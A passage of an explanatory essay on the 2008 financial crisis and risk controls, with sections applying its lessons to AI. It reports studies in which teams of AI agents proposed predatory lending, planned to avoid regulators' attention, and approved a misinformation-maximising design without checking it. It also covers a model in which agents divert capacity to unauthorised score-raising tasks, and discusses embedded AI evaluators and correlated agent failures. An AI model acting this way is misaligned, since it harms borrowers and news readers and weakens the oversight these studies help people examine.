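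Goldman's mortgage desk also broke its value-at-risk limits in 2007, while it was betting against mortgages, and senior managers granted temporary increases. But they watched the position closely and ordered the desk to reduce it when they thought it too large, so raising a limit does not by itself show that controls have failed. Goldman also sold some customers securities that it was betting against, and in 2010 it paid $550 million to settle a Securities and Exchange Commission case accusing it of misleading investors about one CDO. Its controls protected its shareholders but not these customers, as we would expect from a company that optimises shareholder value.

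In November 2007, bank supervisors from five countries interviewed managers at eleven large firms. They reported the results in the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008). Some firms had recognised the danger and reduced it, others had recognised and accepted it, and the rest had not recognised it in time. The earliest had identified the main risks by mid-2006, which gave them up to a year to sell or hedge while doing so was still affordable.

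| | Firms that did better | Firms that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Executives, traders and risk officers discussed risks across the whole firm | Business lines made some decisions in isolation |
| Valuation | Did their own analysis and sometimes sold a few assets to test the price | Relied on ratings and kept super-senior slices at or near face value |
| Funding | Charged desks for using the balance sheet and for possible cash needs | Charged too little or nothing |
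| Measurement | Used several measures, sometimes including total dollar amounts | Depended on a few measures with outdated assumptions |

When the supervisors did the interviews, they already knew which firms had lost money, so they may have been too ready to see good practice at the others. The sample was also small, and the period it covered ended in December 2007, before the worst of the crisis. Still, the description of the weaker firms matches UBS closely.

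For the response test, the firms' new commitments are better evidence than their old holdings.

| Firm | Evidence it had | New commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Ten days of small losses in December 2006 | Sold mortgages and bet against them |
| UBS | Losses at its hedge fund business by spring 2007 | Added super-senior slices from April to June 2007 |
| Citigroup | Worsening subprime loans | Expanded in London until early 2007, then pursued a subprime lender, Argent |
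| Lehman Brothers | A weakening subprime market | Expanded in commercial property, including Archstone in May 2007 |

Only Goldman responded as the shareholder model predicts. UBS and Citigroup fit the routine model much better, since they changed course only after the market had collapsed. Lehman does not fit the routine model well, because its executives saw the subprime trouble and deliberately made a new plan. They may have been pursuing shareholder value with a bad forecast, or they may have been gambling.

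Some evidence also supports the selection model. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission noted that some of UBS's competitors began to withdraw from securitisation in the third quarter of 2006. Towards the end of the boom, the CDO business could continue only because firms such as UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup were willing to keep the top slices. As cautious firms withdrew, the risk collected at the firms that understood it least. The industry's total output would not have revealed that several firms had pulled back, because the industry as a whole carried on.

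### Whether independent risk officers reduced losses

Four firms are too few to show whether strong controls generally helped. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied more than 70 of the largest American banking companies in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013). They scored how strong and independent each bank's risk management was, using questions such as these:

- Does the bank have a chief risk officer, and is that person an executive officer?
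- Is the chief risk officer among the five best-paid executives?
- How large is the chief risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's?
- Does an independent director on the board's risk committee have banking experience?
- How often does that committee meet?

The pay questions measure status. If the chief executive earns $10 million, a risk officer on $4 million is probably harder to ignore than one on $500,000. Ellul and Yerramilli combined the answers into an index, giving the most weight to those that tended to vary together.

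Banks with a higher score before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and better profits and share returns. They also had less tail risk, the risk of extreme losses, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 13 days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year also went with lower tail risk in the next.

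Cautious owners may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, so the risk officer might have made no difference. Banks seem to have lasting attitudes to risk. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Robert Prilmeier and René Stulz found in *This Time Is the Same* (2012) that banks whose shares did badly in the 1998 financial crisis also tended to do badly in the crisis of 2007–2008, and were more likely to fail.

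Ellul and Yerramilli partly answer this objection by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any fixed attitude to risk. But the study cannot rule out that a bank became more cautious in 2003, for example, and therefore both promoted its risk officer and cut its risky lending that year. The study is reasonable evidence that strong risk management helped, but it probably overstates how much a reckless bank would gain by promoting its risk officer.

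Reporting lines may matter as well. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) found that banks did better in the crisis when the chief risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive. This fits Lehman, where the people taking the risks could move the risk officer to another job. But higher status and a different reporting line would have made little difference at UBS, where the risk officers themselves thought the super-senior slices were safe.

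### Ignorance, lack of power and unused power

Ignorance explains most of what happened at UBS. Its risk officers had the power to block deals, and had repeatedly refused the investment bank's requests to finance risky company takeovers. They allowed the super-senior slices because they misjudged the risk. Ignorance also explains much of what happened at Citigroup, where the risk officers shared the traders' confidence in AAA ratings.

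But people can be responsible for their own ignorance. UBS chose mild stress tests, and Lehman left its riskiest investments out of its tests. At Citigroup, the committee that approved the liquidity puts could have asked what was in the CDOs. The executives didn't need secret information to find out whether a profitable business was safe, but they would have had to slow it down.

Bowen and Antoncic are the clearest examples of people who knew something important but lacked the power to act on it. The OCC found a similar pattern at some of the other large banks it supervised. Their formal structures looked sound, but a weak corporate culture discouraged risk managers from challenging the business, and they had too little standing to restrain it. In good times, it is hard to tell whether risk officers are quiet because they have no reason to object or because they have given up objecting, and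 the OCC began to document examples only in mid-2007, when markets were already in trouble.

The best explanation for why Lehman's senior executives and many regulators did not stop the losses is that they did not use their power. The FCIC's majority blamed regulators for this, saying, for example, that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and other regulators could have restrained Citigroup but did not. Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed at the time, told the commission that they had not done enough with the authority they had.

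The legal scholar Wilmarth, in *Citigroup*, thinks regulators probably imposed only one meaningful constraint on the company before it collapsed. In 2005, after a series of scandals, they barred it from making large acquisitions until it improved its controls. They lifted the ban in 2006, and Citigroup then bought several firms in quick succession. The OCC gives a smaller example, also from 2005. It criticised the management of Citibank's riskier credit derivatives, and the bank cut back trading and replaced the managers. So examiners could change a bank's behaviour when they objected to something specific.

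Washington Mutual is the clearest case of regulators knowing about problems and not acting. The Senate inquiry found that the Office of Thrift Supervision recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the lender from 2004 to 2008 without taking forceful action. Washington Mutual's fees supplied more than a tenth of the agency's budget. GAO's *Financial Regulation* (2009), a review by the audit agency of the US Congress, found that examiners at other large institutions had also identified many weaknesses in risk management before the crisis. The examiners told the auditors that they had not acted forcefully because the institutions were financially strong and their managers had presented plans to improve.

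Citigroup's national banks earned $13.1 billion in 2006 and had more capital than the rules required, so an examiner would understandably have hesitated to demand that they stop a profitable business. But high profits were poor evidence of safety, because they came partly from the risks the examiner was supposed to assess.

UBS and Lehman give different results on the unity test. UBS's traders and risk officers mostly agreed and were both wrong, while Lehman's disagreed and the risk-takers got their way. If Lehman's executives had been right about property prices, we would probably call the same events decisive leadership.

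### When teams of AI agents review each other's work

Companies increasingly divide large tasks among several AI agents, which could in principle check one another. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* by comparing single agents with teams of agents running on the same model.

In ten of the experiment's 12 tasks, an AI consultancy wrote a proposal for a business client. The researchers based each of the ten on a large recent enforcement action by a different US federal agency. One was based on the case against Countrywide, which during the mortgage boom charged Black and Hispanic borrowers more than similar white borrowers or steered them into costlier loans. Countrywide paid $335 million to settle the case in 2011. In that task, a regional bank asked for ways to earn more from consumer lending, and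 its most profitable products charged high rates to borrowers with poor credit.

In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software. One program recommended news articles and was supposed to attract as many views as possible, but false articles in its data tended to get more views than true ones. The other program decided which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so a program could save money by missing cases.

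Each consultancy agent had a role, such as research director, cost analyst or web searcher, and the agents communicated by email. To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave the single agent the list of roles and told it to simulate a discussion among them before writing its proposal. Another language model then graded the proposals for business value and for ethics, measured by how well they followed principles adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. For the software, the researchers ran the programs and counted views, false articles, costs and missed cases.

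With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals than the single agent and worse on ethics. Shen and colleagues report that on the lending task, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. The single agent refused to target the most profitable borrowers because it recognised this as predatory lending, and suggested a financial health programme instead. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. It also planned how to attract less attention from regulators.

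Single agents refused more often than teams, and a refusal received a perfect ethics score, which might have exaggerated the gap between the two groups. When Shen and colleagues removed all the refusals, the gap fell only from 2.92 points to 2.27 on the original seven-point scale. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them also found the teams' proposals less ethical, giving them an average score of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

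The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, dividing the work meant that agents with narrow tasks could miss the moral problem. An agent that only had to produce financial projections did not consider who would be harmed, and agents tended to drop any constraint that nobody had written into their instructions. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Second, simply adding more review did not solve the problem, because reviewers approved work without really checking it. In one run of the news task, an agent designed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced program, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict.

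Both problems resemble what happened at the banks. UBS's risk officers reviewed hedges one at a time while nobody capped the total, and Bowen lost his staff after he complained. But the agents, like the models in the profit experiment described earlier, had no bonuses or careers to protect. This makes it more plausible that dividing up work can make oversight fail even when nobody gains from the failure.

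The gap was much smaller on most tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how far a team's score was above or below a single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (ten tasks) | +0.55 | +0.06 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | +0.01 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
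| News recommendation | +0.09 | +0.10 | −0.14 | −0.14 |

On the news task, the newer model recommended less misinformation alone and in a team, but the gap between working alone and working in a team stayed the same. OpenAI's models mostly showed no consistent gap. One scored poorly on ethics even when working alone, and another struggled to send emails in the right format. So teams do not always behave worse than their members, and training the individual model better can help a great deal, but a developer has to test the team to know whether it has.

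The researchers also tested 90 combinations of size, structure and roles for the consultancy. These made little difference to ethics scores, which depended much more on how many agents were told to ignore ethics. If banks are similar, reorganising them would do less than changing what the people in them are trying to achieve.

### Examiners inside banks and evaluators inside AI companies

From 2005, the OCC had about 50 examiners working inside Citibank, supported by economists and other specialists. AI companies have recently begun to let outsiders work inside them too. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees, and compared them to resident bank examiners. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*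 that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study how AI models behave or work internally.

| | OCC examiners at Citibank | METR staff at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The bank's reports, managers and models, but only restricted access to sister companies | Similar to an employee's | Whatever each agreement covers |
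| Right to publish | Findings normally confidential | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Power to stop anything | Could issue formal orders | No legal power | No legal power |

Citigroup put most of its CDO business in companies that the OCC had little right to examine, so the OCC's examiners inside Citibank did not know what was in the CDOs that the bank had promised to support. An assessor with a fixed scope could miss a dangerous project in the same way if the company ran it in a part of the business outside that scope. Giving the assessor access like an employee's should make this less likely.

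AI evaluators have a better right to publish their findings than bank examiners did. Bank supervisors keep findings secret partly because bad news can start a run on a bank that might otherwise have survived. An AI company has no depositors, so it has less reason for secrecy, though it can reasonably want to protect its security measures. But publication changes a company's behaviour only if a reader can put pressure on the company and does so in time. The OCC examined Citibank's London desk in early 2007 and judged the risk high, but the exposure was already considerable. An AI evaluator who judged a company's risk high could publish that finding, but could not order the company to do anything.

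Working inside a company can also make outsiders less willing to criticise it. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, interviewed staff at the New York Fed about why its supervision had failed. They described a culture of deference to the banks, and some worried about examiners who came to see things as the bank did. AI evaluators may be more susceptible to this, because the company invites them in and they may want to be invited back.

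Evaluators with these rights would probably have helped most at a firm like Lehman, where insiders knew about the risk and outsiders did not. If they had reported publicly in January 2008 that Lehman had raised its main risk limit three times in about a year, its lenders might have demanded changes while it could still sell assets. The lenders might also have panicked and brought the firm down earlier. Publication would have helped less at UBS, unless the evaluators had doubted the AAA ratings that nearly everyone else there trusted.

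## How separate profit-seeking banks brought down the system

Better risk officers might have saved UBS or Lehman Brothers, but no bank could make itself completely safe, because the value of its securities and its ability to borrow depended on what other banks did. Losses on the mortgages themselves came to several hundred billion dollars, while the American stock market lost about $8 trillion between October 2007 and October 2008. In *Deciphering the Liquidity and Credit Crunch 2007–2008*, Brunnermeier (2009) tries to explain how the smaller loss could lead to the larger one. His question concerns systemic risk, the risk that the whole financial system fails rather than a single firm.

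The system failed largely because banks took steps that made sense for each bank alone but did great damage when they all took them. This kind of harm can occur even if no bank has a bad goal, so it differs from the danger people usually have in mind when they compare companies with AI.

### When every bank sells to protect itself

Suppose a bank owns securities worth 100, with 90 of debt and 10 of capital, and wants to keep its leverage at 10 to 1. If prices fall by 1%, the securities are worth 99. The bank still owes 90, so its capital falls to 9 and its leverage rises to 11 to 1. To get back to 10 to 1, it must sell securities worth 9 and use the money to repay debt. This example follows *Liquidity and Leverage* (Adrian and Shin, 2008).

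One small bank doing this hardly moves prices, but if many banks do it, their sales push prices down and they all have to sell again. The table uses an assumed price drop of a further 1% for each round of selling.

| | Securities | Debt | Capital | Must sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 90 | 10 | Nothing |
| Prices fall 1% | 99 | 90 | 9 | 9 |
| Prices fall another 1% | 89.1 | 81 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
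| Prices fall another 1% | 80.2 | 72.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

After seven falls, prices are less than 7% lower, but the bank has lost more than half its capital and has 4.8 left. A bank that refused to sell would have only 3.2 left, because it would have held all its securities as prices fell. If no bank had sold, prices would have fallen by 1% and every bank would still have 9. Each bank is therefore better off selling when the others sell, even though they would all have much more capital if none of them sold.

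Whether such a spiral dies out depends on leverage and on how far sales move prices. A bank with leverage L that suffers a price fall of x% has to sell about (L − 1)x% of its holdings. If selling 1% of holdings lowers prices by λ%, the next price fall is

λ × (L − 1) × x%

Each fall is smaller than the one before if λ(L − 1) is below 1, and larger if it is above 1. If λ is 0.05 and leverage is 10, an initial fall of 1% grows to about 1.8% in total and then stops. With the same λ and leverage of 25, roughly Lehman's in November 2005, each fall is a fifth larger than the one before, and selling continues until outside buyers step in or the banks fail.

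The same rule makes banks grow in a boom. If prices rise by 1%, the bank has securities worth 101 and capital of 11, so it borrows 9 to buy more securities, which brings its holdings to 110. If all this buying raises prices by another 1%, the bank has 111.1 of securities and 12.1 of capital, and it borrows to buy another 9.9. Prices have risen by about 2%, the bank has grown by 21%, and its debt has gone from 90 to 108.9. Adrian and Shin suggest that banks in this position have spare capacity, like a factory with idle machines, and look for people to lend to. That may be partly why lenders gave mortgages to borrowers they had previously turned away.

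In American data from 1963 to 2006, households mostly did nothing when house prices rose, so their leverage fell. Commercial banks kept their leverage roughly constant, as in the example. At securities firms, which included the big Wall Street investment banks, leverage rose when assets grew and fell when assets shrank, so these firms bought more in booms and sold more in slumps than a constant target would require. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since any firm that grows by borrowing increases both its assets and its leverage. But it does show that these firms grew by borrowing and shrank by repaying debt, as the spiral requires.

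Value at risk helps to explain why. If a bank holds capital equal to its value at risk, and that is 4% of its assets, its leverage is 25. If markets become more volatile and value at risk doubles to 8% of assets, leverage has to fall to 12.5. The bank must then sell half its assets, even if it has not yet lost anything. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, shows that securities firms had high leverage when their measured value at risk was low, and low leverage when it was high. Tying capital to value at risk was meant to keep each bank safe, but it encouraged all of them to borrow in calm years and sell in a panic.

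### How the lenders withdrew

Investment banks financed many of their securities with repurchase agreements, known as repos. In a repo, a bank sells a security and promises to buy it back soon, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. *Securitized banking and the run on repo* (Gorton and Metrick, 2012) gives the example of a bank that sells a bond worth $100 for $80. The $20 difference, called a haircut of 20%, protects the lender, who can keep the bond if the bank does not buy it back.

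The bank has to fund the haircut from its own capital or from another lender. If it uses only its own capital, $1 can support $20 of securities at a 5% haircut, but only $2 at a 50% haircut. A higher haircut therefore has the same effect as depositors withdrawing some of their money.

Between 2000 and 2007, the share of investment banks' assets financed by overnight repos roughly doubled. Gorton and Metrick's index of the average haircut on collateral other than US government bonds then rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50% in late 2008. Lenders stopped accepting some kinds of collateral altogether. In their hypothetical example, Gorton and Metrick start with banks that borrow $10 trillion through repos with no haircut. If the average haircut rises to 20%, the banks have to find $2 trillion elsewhere.

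Falling prices and rising haircuts make each other worse. In Brunnermeier's example, an investor owns $100 million of assets, bought with $10 million of its own money and $90 million of loans. The assets fall in value to $95 million, which halves the investor's capital to $5 million. At the old haircut of 10%, the investor can hold only $50 million of assets and has to sell $45 million. If lenders also raise the haircut to 20%, it can hold only $25 million and has to sell $70 million.

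Lenders can have several reasons to become stricter just when assets are cheap. A sudden price fall can be a sign of further falls. Lenders may also suspect that borrowers have already sold their good assets and are offering the bad ones as collateral. And a lender that estimates risk from recent prices will raise its estimate after a crash, even if the crash has made the asset a bargain.

Lenders also have a reason to withdraw early if they expect others to. Suppose 100 people have each put $1 million into a fund that owns $50 million in cash and $50 million in bonds, and the bonds would fetch only $30 million if sold in a hurry. The first 50 people to withdraw get all their money back, and the other 50 share $30 million, losing 40% each. Even somebody who thinks the bonds are sound should withdraw if he expects the rest to do so.

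Bear Stearns shows how little it can take to start a run. On 11 March 2008, after trading hours, a hedge fund asked Goldman Sachs to take over a contract that would increase Goldman's exposure to Bear Stearns. Goldman agreed the next morning, but somebody mistook the delay for a refusal, and the supposed refusal leaked to the press. The news worried the hedge funds that kept money at Bear Stearns. Within a day or so, Bear Stearns could no longer borrow in the repo market. The bank was already weak, so the misunderstanding was probably not decisive, but lenders could join the run without being greedy or foolish.

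Economists disagree about how important repos were. Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov (2014), in *Sizing Up Repo*, examined lending by money market funds and securities lenders, which supplied much of the cash. Their repo loans against privately issued asset-backed securities almost disappeared, but the fall was only $182 billion. Asset-backed commercial paper fell by $662 billion and began to fall earlier, in the summer of 2007. Commercial banks often promised to support this kind of short-term debt, as Citigroup did with its liquidity puts.

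Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found that the fall in repo lending was concentrated at a few important firms, including Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup. They had no data on repos between dealers or between dealers and hedge funds, where Gorton and Metrick had observed the steep rise in haircuts. Gorton, Laarits and Metrick later found that the haircut on a type of collateral was related to how likely banks were to bring it to the Federal Reserve's emergency lending programmes. This suggests that the haircuts did push banks out of the private market. The most reasonable reading is that several kinds of short-term lenders ran, and that repos mattered more for particular investment banks than for short-term funding as a whole.

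Banks tried to reduce their exposure to one another too. In the week after Lehman's bankruptcy, the large investment banks all bought insurance against each other's default. The price of that insurance almost doubled, which made every bank look more likely to fail. Banks also hoarded cash because they did not know how much they would need or whether they could borrow it later.

Brunnermeier calls the underlying problem a fire-sale externality. A bank that decides how much to borrow considers what a forced sale would cost its own shareholders, but not what the resulting fall in prices would cost other owners of the same assets. Even a perfect maximiser of shareholder value would therefore borrow more than is good for society. This makes the survival test harder to interpret, because a bank can fail after decisions that were each reasonable for its shareholders.

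### How spreading risk made banks alike

Forced sales do the most damage when banks own the same assets. Banks often do, because the usual advice for reducing risk is to spread investments widely, and banks that all follow it end up with similar holdings.

Suppose there are two banks and two assets, and each asset fares independently of the other. In a given year an asset has a 90% chance of holding its value, an 8% chance of losing 20% and a 2% chance of losing 50%. Each bank fails if it loses more than 12% of its investments. If each bank buys a different asset, it fails whenever its asset falls. If both banks split their money equally between the two assets, a single 20% fall costs each of them only 10%, and they survive. They fail if either asset loses 50%, or if both lose 20%:

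1 − 0.98² + 0.08² = 4.6%

| | Chance that a particular bank fails | Chance that exactly one fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bank holds a different asset | 10% | 18% | 1% |
| Both banks hold half of each | 4.6% | 0% | 4.6% |

Each bank has cut its own risk by more than half, but the banks are now more than four times as likely to fail together. If two failures at once did twice as much harm as one, spreading the risk would still be better for society. In this example, spreading the risk is worse only if a double failure does more than five times as much harm as a single one. That could easily be true of banks, since a surviving bank can buy a failed one's assets and take over its customers, but when all of them fail, nobody is left to do so.

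In *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) analyse this conflict in mathematical models with more banks and assets. They suggest that regulators should encourage banks to diversify in different ways. With four assets in the example above, one bank could split its money between the first two and the other bank between the last two. Each would still have a 4.6% chance of failing, but the chance of both failing together would be only 0.2%. This is harder to arrange in practice because assets that seem unrelated in normal times can all lose value in a panic, when banks sell whatever they can.

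Something like this happened to hedge funds in early August 2007. Many funds that traded on statistical models lost large amounts within days, and the losses forced them to sell. They had made similar trades, so each fund's sales added to the others' losses. The funds had no common owner and had not coordinated, but they had presumably all looked for profitable patterns in much the same data.

This danger can be hard to see from inside a single firm. Traders and risk officers studied their own bank's holdings, as their jobs required, and had little information about what other banks owned. Haldane and May write in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* that before the crisis, people designed new financial products to improve returns for individual institutions and gave "essentially no attention" to how those products might affect the stability of the whole system.

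### Why it can pay to fail together

Banks may also have had a reason to be alike, because a government can let one bank fail much more easily than it can let most of them fail. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, build a model around the fact that some kinds of rescue cost about the same however many banks they help. When a central bank cuts interest rates to help banks, it cuts them for everyone, so savers lose income and some bad projects get cheap loans. It will accept those costs only if enough banks are in trouble.

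In a simple example with ten banks, a bank that borrows long-term earns 5 every year, while a bank that borrows overnight earns 8 in a normal year. One year in five is a crisis, in which an overnight borrower loses 20 if the government does nothing and breaks even if the government cuts rates. Each failed bank would cost the economy 10, and cutting rates costs 45, so the government cuts rates if five or more banks would otherwise fail.

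| | Average yearly earnings |
|---|---|
| Borrow long-term | 5 |
| Borrow overnight, no rescue | 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 20 = 2.4 |
| Borrow overnight, with rescue | 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 |

If the other nine banks are careful, the tenth should be careful too, because nobody will rescue a bank that fails alone. But if at least four of the others gamble by borrowing overnight, it should join them. The banks can therefore settle into all being careful or all gambling, and they can end up all gambling without conspiring.

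In Farhi and Tirole's model, breaking a big bank into small ones achieves nothing, because the small ones would take the same risks and the government would rescue them as a group. Limiting short-term debt works better. They also point out that if some banks take on too much short-term debt by mistake, they make a rescue more likely, and other banks can then profit by copying them on purpose. So a few banks that fit the routine model could make recklessness profitable for banks that fit the shareholder model.

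This model is theoretical, and it is doubtful how much expected rescues influenced bank executives. Shareholders lost heavily even in the rescues. The government took about 80% of AIG in return for its first loan, and Bear Stearns shareholders received $10 for shares that had traded at around $150 a year before. Lehman's shareholders got nothing. Lenders to the rescued firms did much better, so expected rescues probably explain more about why lenders charged banks so little than about why executives took risks. Cheap loans would still have encouraged the banks to borrow.

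### Why a careful bank lost business

In July 2007 Charles Prince, then chief executive of Citigroup, gave the best-known description of the pressure to keep up with rivals. He said things would get complicated when the music stopped, but that while it was still playing "you've got to get up and dance", and that Citigroup was still dancing. The interview was about loans for company buyouts, though people often quote the remark as if it were about mortgages. Prince later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that no single bank could credibly have withdrawn from buyout lending.

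This makes some sense, since a bank that stopped making risky loans in 2004 would have reported lower profits than its rivals for about three years. Its best traders might have left, and shareholders might have replaced its chief executive before events proved him right. Brunnermeier reports that by early 2007 many observers worried about a credit bubble but were reluctant to bet against it, because riding it a while longer seemed more profitable. An investor who expects a crash but doesn't know when it will come can lose a lot of money by acting too soon.

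But banks still had a choice despite their rivalry. Goldman Sachs began to cut its mortgage risk in December 2006 and profited as a result, and some of UBS's competitors had started to withdraw a few months earlier. Citigroup could have made fewer buyout loans and accepted a smaller share of the market. Prince's remark is therefore good evidence that he felt the pressure the selection model describes, but weaker evidence that he could not have resisted it.

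The remark also fits the shareholder model only partly. Under that model, a bank that expects liquidity to dry up should at least prepare, for example by holding more cash or borrowing for longer periods. Citigroup had instead written its liquidity puts, and by his own account Prince did not yet know about its super-senior holdings, so his bank was in more danger than he realised.

### Whether anyone saw it coming

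Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, had described much of the danger in a paper he presented in August 2005 at a conference of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He argued that investment managers' pay encouraged them to take risks that rarely materialise but cause large losses when they do. He said it also encouraged them to copy each other, because a manager who loses money along with everyone else doesn't look especially bad. He warned that if banks suffered losses and nobody knew which ones had them, banks might stop lending to one another. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, told the conference he found the paper's premise largely misguided.

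Rajan described what could happen, but he did not say when or predict that American mortgages would be the cause. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's majority went further and called the crisis avoidable. Evidence described earlier points the other way. Securitisation managers bought homes for themselves during the boom, and Lehman's analysts gave a housing "meltdown" a probability of only 5%.

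These views can be reconciled, because a crisis can be avoidable even if almost nobody expects it, just as a fire code can save people from a fire that nobody predicted. If regulators had demanded more capital in 2004, they would have reduced the damage without having to forecast a fall in house prices. The mechanisms weren't new either. Economists had published a standard model of bank runs in 1983, and Adrian and Shin finished the first version of their paper on leverage in June 2007, just before the crisis began.

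Few people inside the banks seem to have expected a crisis on this scale, though some expected trouble, and outsiders had explained how it could spread. Most bankers neither sought a collapse of the whole system nor decided to accept one as a consequence of their actions. They had little reason to study the possibility, because no bank could prevent a collapse alone and nobody's bonus depended on it.

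### What higher capital requirements and stress tests changed

A bank that starts with 20 of capital for every 100 of assets has a leverage of 5. If prices fall 1%, it has to sell 4 of assets to restore that ratio, while a bank that started with 10 of capital has to sell 9. More capital lets a bank absorb larger losses and also sell less when prices fall, which does less harm to others.

Basel III, the international rules that followed the crisis, raised the minimum for common shareholders' equity, the best kind of capital, from 2% to 4.5% of assets weighted by risk. It also added a buffer of 2.5%, and more for the largest banks. A strict minimum can force a bank that has just made a loss to sell assets to get back above it. The buffer reduces this risk because a bank may use it up in bad times, although it must then limit dividends and bonuses. Basel III also set a minimum ratio of capital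 to total assets that ignores risk weights, which limits the damage if the weights are wrong, as they were for AAA-rated slices of CDOs.

Capital alone does not stop a run. As Columbia Business School explains, many banks appeared to have enough capital during the crisis but did not have enough cash when people wanted their money back. Regulators therefore now require large banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

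Stress tests estimate what banks would lose in a severe recession. The Federal Reserve first ran them on 19 large institutions in early 2009, and found that ten together needed about $75 billion in extra capital. Before the crisis, UBS had chosen its own scenarios, which were mild. Under the newer tests, the regulator picks the scenario and applies it to every large bank at once, so it can see whether they would all lose money in the same way. But banks may start to choose assets that do well in the regulator's scenario, which would make them more alike even as they looked safer in the test.

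Adrian, Kiff and Shin (2018) report in *Liquidity, Leverage, and Regulation Ten Years after the Global Financial Crisis* that bank leverage has declined since the crisis, and they judge that the system has become safer "at limited unintended cost". Money and Banking's *Leverage ratio* reports that banks usually argue for lower capital requirements, while academic economists usually conclude that even the current ones are too low. Bank runs still happen. In March 2023 depositors at Silicon Valley Bank, which was exempt from the strictest liquidity rules, asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day, and the bank failed.

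### When many AI agents interact

A company can test one AI agent thoroughly and still not know what will happen when thousands of them deal with each other. The earlier experiments on AI consultancies studied agents working for the same organisation, but in markets, agents would act for different owners, as banks do. Evidence on this comes from experiments with real language models and from mathematical models that make assumptions about how agents behave.

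In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) ran experiments in which language models played 15 depositors at a bank. Over 12 rounds, each depositor decided whether to leave its money in or take it out. The bank paid withdrawals from its cash and then by selling assets at a discount. It would survive if the depositors stayed. The depositors were not told to cause trouble. They could not communicate, and saw only their own position and the bank's finances as of the previous round.

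The bank failed in 77% of the runs, and with four of the seven models it failed every time. In a similar game, eight creditors decided whether to renew their loans to a borrower, and 83% of the runs ended in default. In a third game, backers pledged money to a new project and got it back if the project did not go ahead. Only 23% of those runs failed. Hesitation did less harm there because a backer who waited did not use up anyone else's money.

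These experiments are better evidence that capable models do not reliably avoid a run than of how often they would start one. Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which the bank could either survive or fail. The models also gave a probability of withdrawing, and the program used it to draw the decision at random. A depositor that reports a 10% chance of withdrawing in every round has a 72% chance of withdrawing at some point in 12 rounds, even though it would probably stay if it had to make one firm choice.

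Letting depositors form a coalition whose members had to give notice before they withdrew cut the bank's failure rate from 77% to 26%. Paying depositors to stay also helped, but the bank then owed them the money, which weakened it somewhat. Commitments worked best when many depositors made them early, before withdrawals had started to prompt more withdrawals. American banks did something comparable in nineteenth-century panics, when they jointly backed certificates that people could use in place of cash.

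Similarity may be a bigger problem for AI agents than for banks, because many agents run on copies of the same model. Suppose 1,000 agents each make a serious mistake on one day in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, there will be about ten on a typical day and almost never more than 25. If the mistakes all come from one flaw in the shared model, there may be none for 99 days and 1,000 on the next. The average is the same, but adding more agents would not help in the second case, because they would have the flaw too.

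Nagaraj and Lee (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, develop this idea in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, using mathematical models with illustrative numbers. They show that a group of agents with the same underlying model keeps a minimum level of extreme risk however large the group becomes. They conclude that monitoring cannot remove this risk, and that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance. Their conclusion about monitoring depends on their assumption that a reviewer cannot intercept an irreversible action. A bank could make some of these actions reversible by delaying large payments for an hour. Fu and colleagues' experiments could not test whether using different models would help, because every agent in a given run used the same one. Using different models might not be enough if agents also follow one another. In Nagaraj and Lee's models,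 agents that defer to each other more under stress become more likely to fail together, even without a shared shock.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, which also uses a theoretical model, analyses when markets punish firms whose agents behave badly. Each firm's agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises the agent's score. The agent's objective includes both this score and the firm's profit. If agents everywhere neglect useful work, firms want fewer employees and wages fall. Additional useful work by AI then becomes more profitable, so the agents shift capacity back to it.

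But the model also assumes that the more capacity agents divert, the more likely is a common loss that destroys part of every firm's income. Let q be the probability of this loss and ρ the share of income that survives it. The agent then values an extra unit of profit at only

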